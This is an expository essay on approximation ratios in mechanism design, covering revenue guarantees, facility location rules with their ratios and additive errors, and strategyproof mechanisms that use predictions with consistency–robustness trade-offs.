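Many of the best guaranteed ratios are well above 1, whether the loss comes from computation or from incentives. Hartline (2010), in *Approximation in Mechanism Design*, imagines a theorist presenting a seller with an elegant mechanism with a ratio of 2. The seller will probably be disappointed, because the mechanism may earn only half of the optimal profit.

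### What a ratio of 2 can teach

Hartline's main answer is that the theory should reveal what good mechanisms have in common, and that optimal mechanisms often don't reveal this. For example, a gambler sees $n$ prizes one at a time and may keep only one. The gambler knows the distribution of each prize in advance and must take or refuse it before seeing the next. The best strategy, worked out backwards from the last prize, has a separate threshold for each prize, and the thresholds change if the order does. A much simpler strategy is to take the first prize above a single threshold, chosen so that the chance of ending up with nothing is one half. As with the posted price for a single good, this wins on average at least half as much as someone who could see all the prizes in advance. The simple strategy shows that the gambler has to balance the risk of stopping too early against the risk of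 never stopping, and that a good threshold doesn't depend on the order of the prizes.

Hartline uses ratios to find out which features of a problem matter. A feature is a detail if some mechanism without it still achieves a constant ratio, meaning one that doesn't grow with the number of agents or goods, and it is essential if no such mechanism does. Competition between bidders is a detail for a seller who wants revenue from a single item, because the seller can offer the item to bidders one by one at fixed prices and still expect at least half the revenue of the best auction. Payments are essential for total value, because an auctioneer who can't charge for the item can't guarantee a ratio better than $n$, the number of bidders.

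By the same test, lotteries are a detail when a town places one library to limit the longest walk, but they are essential when it places two libraries to limit the total walking distance, because only a lottery then achieves a constant ratio.

Half of the revenue is too much to call a detail, and Hartline also gives the seller more practical answers. The ratio describes the worst of many settings, and a simulation can show how the mechanism would perform in the seller's own setting. The alternative is often an improvised mechanism with no guarantee. If the seller simulates both and uses whichever earns more, that choice is also within a factor of 2 of the optimum. A simple mechanism may even earn more than the "optimal" one if the model leaves something out, such as collusion between bidders.

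### Was the optimum ever available?

Roughgarden and Talgam-Cohen give four answers to the question of what use a 63% guarantee is. The most important is that nobody can run the VCG mechanism in an auction of more than a few goods, so full optimality is "only a utopia in the analyst's mind". The auctioneer can only choose between a suboptimal mechanism with a good guarantee and one without.

How convincing this reply is depends on why the optimum is unattainable. For scheduling on unrelated machines, the reply holds for any designer who insists on strategyproofness. For a town that can't charge its residents, the ratio of 2 measures the loss caused by the ban on payments, and the town could reconsider the ban. A designer willing to give up strategyproofness has further options.

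A computational obstacle may not arise in practice. Roughgarden and Talgam-Cohen describe a 2016–17 auction in which the US Federal Communications Commission bought broadcasting frequencies back from television stations. It is NP-hard to check whether a given set of stations can all stay on air in the remaining frequencies, but existing software could do it for the real stations. But no one knew an effective method for finding the most valuable set of stations to keep on air, so the designers had to approximate.

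This auction also illustrates the reply that mechanisms usually do better than their worst case. In simulations, a greedy method achieved 95% of the best value on average, although greedy methods guarantee no fixed percentage for this problem. The simulated cases had to be small enough for a computer to find the optimum for comparison. Sometimes an extra assumption makes it possible to prove a better guarantee. Suppose bidders of known sizes compete for a shared capacity, and a greedy mechanism accepts them in order of value per unit of size. With a safeguard for one very large bidder, it guarantees 50% of the best value. If no bidder needs more than 5% of the capacity, the guarantee rises to 95%, because the mechanism stops only when less than 5% is left and has filled the rest with the bidders who have the highest value per unit.

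The remaining replies concern the ratio itself. Roughgarden and Talgam-Cohen think researchers take it too literally, since the aim is to find useful designs and learn how much a restriction worsens the outcome. Whether 63% is a lot depends on the context, and the best justification for that guarantee is a proof that no mechanism of the same kind can guarantee more. With such a proof, designers know when to stop looking for a better guarantee, but not which of several mechanisms with the same guarantee to use.

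### Unknown distributions and simple rules

Hartline, and Roughgarden and Talgam-Cohen, also defend approximation for reasons unrelated to computing time or honesty. One is that the designer may not know the distribution of the agents' values. Suppose a seller faces one buyer and knows only what an earlier buyer, whose value was drawn from the same distribution, was willing to pay. If the seller charges that amount, the average revenue is at least half what the best price would earn, provided that the distribution is *regular*.

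To see why, let $R(q)$ be the revenue from the price at which the buyer buys with probability $q$. A distribution is regular if this curve is concave, meaning that it never bends upwards. Drawing a price at random from the distribution amounts to drawing $q$ uniformly between 0 and 1, so the average revenue is the area under the curve. A concave curve lies above the triangle that has the same base and peak, and therefore

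$$\int_0^1 R(q)\,dq \;\ge\; \tfrac12 \max_q R(q).$$

For example, if values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, then $R(q)=q(1-q)$. The best price earns 1/4 and the random price earns 1/6, which is two thirds as much.

Some assumption about the distribution is unavoidable. Roughgarden gives the example of a buyer whose value is $M$ with probability $1/M$ and zero otherwise. A price of $M$ earns 1 on average, but for any fixed number of earlier buyers, if $M$ is large enough, almost certainly all of them had a value of zero, so the seller learns nothing about $M$.

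The other reason is that designers want simple rules. If bidders' values come from different distributions, the auction with the highest expected revenue converts each bid using the bidder's whole distribution, and it sometimes gives the item to a lower bidder. A seller can instead run a second-price auction with a minimum price for each bidder, set at the price that would be best if that bidder were the only one. For regular distributions, this earns at least half as much expected revenue. The seller could run the complicated auction here, so the ratio measures the largest share of revenue the seller could lose by choosing the simpler one.

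### Comparing people's costs

The yes-or-no properties that economists traditionally use, such as Pareto efficiency, depend only on how each agent ranks the outcomes. But to calculate a ratio, a designer has to compare or add up different people's burdens. If one resident finds a kilometre twice as tiring as another, the midpoint between them no longer minimizes the burden on the worse-off resident, and a ratio of distances doesn't measure the ratio of burdens.

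Roughgarden and Talgam-Cohen avoid this objection by considering only objectives whose numerical values are meaningful in themselves, such as revenue, or total value when agents can make payments in a common currency. Without payments there is no common currency. The designer can still count kilometres or transplants, but has to decide that each counts equally, whoever walks the kilometre or gets the kidney, a decision that Pareto efficiency doesn't require.

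### Adding a constant

Even if costs are comparable, the ratio depends on what the designer counts as a cost. Suppose the longest walk to a library is 1 kilometre when it could have been 0.5, a ratio of 2. If everyone also has to travel 10 kilometres to reach the street, the costs become 11 and 10.5, and the ratio falls to about 1.05. The extra journey doesn't change anyone's reason to lie, and the longest walk is still half a kilometre longer than it needs to be.

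In *Truthful Facility Location with Additive Errors*, Golomb and Tzamos (2017) use the *additive error* instead of a ratio. This is the largest difference between a rule's cost and the lowest possible cost. Adding a constant to both costs doesn't change this error. They give the example of colleagues choosing a time for a meeting. A ratio of 2 allows a six-hour wait if the best time makes someone wait three hours, but it allows no wait at all if the best time suits everyone perfectly, even though five minutes would hardly matter.

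The additive error doubles when the street becomes twice as long, so it is useful only if the street has a known maximum length. The ratio stays the same whether the street is measured in metres or miles. Roughgarden and Talgam-Cohen mostly use ratios for this reason, though they accept that absolute guarantees can also be meaningful.

### Rules with the same ratio

A ratio can also fail to separate good rules from bad ones. Procaccia and Tennenholtz point out that every site between the two outermost residents keeps the longest walk within twice the optimum. Any site outside that range exceeds this limit. The sites within the range are also exactly the Pareto efficient ones, so for the maximum cost on a line, a guarantee of 2 is equivalent to Pareto efficiency. A dictatorship, which always builds at the same resident's home, therefore achieves the best deterministic ratio.

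The additive error does separate these rules. On a street from 0 to 1, with residents at both ends, a dictatorship makes one of them walk 1 when the longest walk could have been 1/2, so its error is 1/2. Golomb and Tzamos propose the *phantom-half* rule, which builds at 1/2 if that point lies between the outermost reports and otherwise at the report closest to 1/2. Its error is at most 1/4, and they prove that no deterministic strategyproof rule can guarantee less. The lottery over the two ends and the midpoint, which improves the ratio from 2 to 1.5, also has an error of 1/4, so by this measure it is no better than phantom-half. The best lottery has an error of 1/6.

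*Equitable Mechanism Design for Facility Location* (Walsh, 2025) compares rules by how equally they treat people. An agent's utility is 1 minus the distance to the facility, and the *Gini index*, a standard measure of inequality, is 0 when all utilities are equal. No strategyproof rule has a bounded ratio for this index. With residents at 0 and 1/2, only a facility at 1/4 makes the index 0. Any other location makes the ratio infinite, because it divides a positive index by 0. For the same reason, a rule with a bounded ratio must put the facility at 1/2 when the reports are 0 and 1. The resident at 1/2 in the first case would therefore gain by reporting 1, since the facility would move from 1/4 to 1/2.

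If the designer instead maximizes 1 minus the Gini index, the phantom-half rule has a ratio of at most 6/5, and no deterministic strategyproof rule that is Pareto efficient and treats agents alike can guarantee a lower ratio. The table compares three rules on a street from 0 to 1.

| Rule | Ratio for longest walk | Additive error for longest walk | Ratio for lowest utility | Ratio for 1 minus the Gini index |
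|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leftmost report | 2 | 1/2 | unbounded | $n$ |
| Median report | 2 | 1/2 | unbounded | 2 |
| Phantom-half | 2 | 1/4 | 3/2 | 6/5 |

The resident with the longest walk also has the lowest utility, so the same site is best by both measures. Their ratios differ only because utility is 1 minus distance. Roughgarden and Talgam-Cohen advise changing the model or the benchmark when a ratio isn't informative, and they claim only that the mechanism with the best guarantee is always worth considering. That is sensible, but the designer still has to decide which measure to trust.

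### Using a prediction without relying on it

A worst-case ratio also leaves out whatever the designer knows in advance. A town may have old surveys or travel data that suggest where the library should go. In *Learning-Augmented Mechanism Design*, Agrawal, Balkanski and colleagues (2022) show how a strategyproof rule can use such a prediction and still have a guarantee if the prediction is wrong. They evaluate each rule by two ratios. Its *consistency* is the worst ratio when the prediction is correct, and its *robustness* is the worst ratio over all predictions.

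To limit the longest walk on a line, the MinMaxP rule builds at the predicted best site if that site lies between the outermost reports, and otherwise at the outermost report closest to the prediction. With residents at 0, 2 and 10, the best site is 5, and the longest walk from there is 5. If the town predicts 5, the rule achieves this optimum. If the town predicts 7, the rule builds at 7 and the longest walk is 7. If the town predicts 30, the rule builds at 10 and the longest walk is 10, twice the optimum.

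The resident at 10 can't gain by exaggerating. If the prediction is 7, a report of 20 doesn't move the library, and if the prediction is 30, the library is already at this resident's home. The rule is strategyproof in general because it is one of Moulin's medians, with all $n-1$ phantom reports at the predicted site. A correct prediction is the midpoint of the outermost reports, so the rule puts the library there and the consistency is 1. The library is always within the range of the reports, so the robustness is 2, the best that a deterministic strategyproof rule can achieve even without a prediction.

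Chan, Lin and Wang prove in *Strategyproof Facility Location with Prediction* (2025) that no other deterministic strategyproof rule that treats agents alike has a consistency below 2 and a bounded robustness. Suppose three residents live at 4, 4 and 6, and the town correctly predicts that the best location is 5. If the rule put one phantom at 4 and the other at 5, the median of the five points would be 4, and the longest walk would be 2 instead of 1. A similar example rules out any phantom that isn't at the prediction. Many such rules have a worst-case ratio of 2, but only this one also chooses the best location whenever the prediction is correct.

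A prediction that is slightly wrong still helps. Let $\eta$ be the distance between the predicted and the best site, divided by the longest walk from the best site. MinMaxP then has a ratio of at most

$$1+\min(1,\eta),$$

so a prediction of 7 in the example gives $\eta=0.4$ and a ratio of 1.4. Chan and colleagues prove that no deterministic strategyproof rule can do better for any value of $\eta$. They also analyse a mixture that uses MinMaxP half the time and the lottery over the ends and the midpoint otherwise. Its ratio is 1.25 for a correct prediction and at most 1.75 for a wrong one.

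### When using a prediction has a cost

In the plane, improving the result for correct predictions worsens the worst case. Agrawal and colleagues apply MinMaxP to each coordinate separately, which gives a consistency of 1 but a robustness of $1+\sqrt2$, about 2.41, compared with 2 for the best rule without predictions. Suppose the residents live at $(0,1)$, $(1,0)$ and $(-1/\sqrt2,-1/\sqrt2)$. The best site is the origin, which is 1 away from each of them. If the town wrongly predicts $(1,1)$, the rule selects that point, because each coordinate lies within the range of the reports, and the third resident has to walk 2.41. Agrawal and colleagues prove that any deterministic strategyproof rule that treats agents alike must have a robustness of at least $1+\sqrt2$ if its consistency is below 2.

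For the total distance in the plane, the designer chooses how much to trust the prediction by setting how many copies of the predicted site to add to the agents' reports. The rule then takes the coordinate-wise median. If the number of copies is 10% of the number of agents, the ratio is at most about 1.29 when the prediction is right and 1.58 when it isn't. No deterministic strategyproof rule that treats agents alike offers a better trade-off, but Barak improves both figures, to about 1.27 and 1.56, by first rotating the axes at random.

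The choice of measure matters here too. In *Mechanism Design for Facility Location using Predictions* (Walsh, 2025), the objective is again the lowest utility, where utility is 1 minus distance. If residents live at 0 and 1 and the town predicts 0, MinMaxP builds at 0 and leaves one resident with a utility of 0, although a utility of 1/2 was possible for both, so its robustness is unbounded. Walsh fixes this by moving extreme predictions towards the middle. If the rule treats any prediction below 1/4 as 1/4 and any above 3/4 as 3/4, its consistency is about 1.17 and its robustness is 2.5.

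The same change makes the rule worse if we measure distance. Suppose residents live at 0 and 0.2 and the town correctly predicts 0.1. The rule treats the prediction as 0.25 and builds at 0.2, so the longest walk is 0.2 instead of 0.1, a ratio of 2. The lowest utility falls only from 0.9 to 0.8, a ratio of 1.125. A town would have to decide whether it cares more about making short walks as short as possible or about preventing very long ones.

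For scheduling on unrelated machines, relying on predicted job times carries a risk. Chan, Lin and Wang (2026), in *Consistency–Robustness Tradeoffs for Strategyproof Scheduling with Predictions*, prove that a deterministic strategyproof mechanism with a consistency of $C>1$ has a robustness of at least

$$\max\Big\{n,\ \frac{C}{C-1}\Big\}.$$

With ten machines, the worst-case ratio without predictions is 10. A mechanism that comes within 1% of the best schedule when the prediction is right has a worst-case ratio of at least 101. This lower bound exceeds 10 only if $C$, the ratio guaranteed when the prediction is right, is below 10/9. It therefore doesn't rule out a mechanism that achieves $C = 10/9$ and keeps the worst-case ratio at 10. The paper also finds the exact trade-off for mechanisms that assign each job separately, using weights based on the prediction.

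*Knowing Who, Not How Much* (Goldner, Mohan and Tsilivis, 2026) studies a mechanism that serves agents who arrive in random order and aims to maximize what they gain after their payments. Even accurate predictions of the agents' values, or of the highest value, don't help. If a seller knows that someone values an item at 100, a price close to 100 will identify that person but leave them almost no gain. Predicting who has the highest value does help, because the mechanism can then find that person without a high price. With a correct prediction, the mechanism achieves a constant ratio to the best outcome under full information, and with a wrong one it still achieves a constant ratio to the best that any mechanism could implement.

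All these guarantees assume that the agents' reports can't influence the prediction. If a town bases its prediction on earlier surveys, residents who expect it to build again have a reason to lie in those surveys. Hartline describes the same problem for sellers who learn the distribution of values from past sales, because buyers who expect to return may hide what they are willing to pay.
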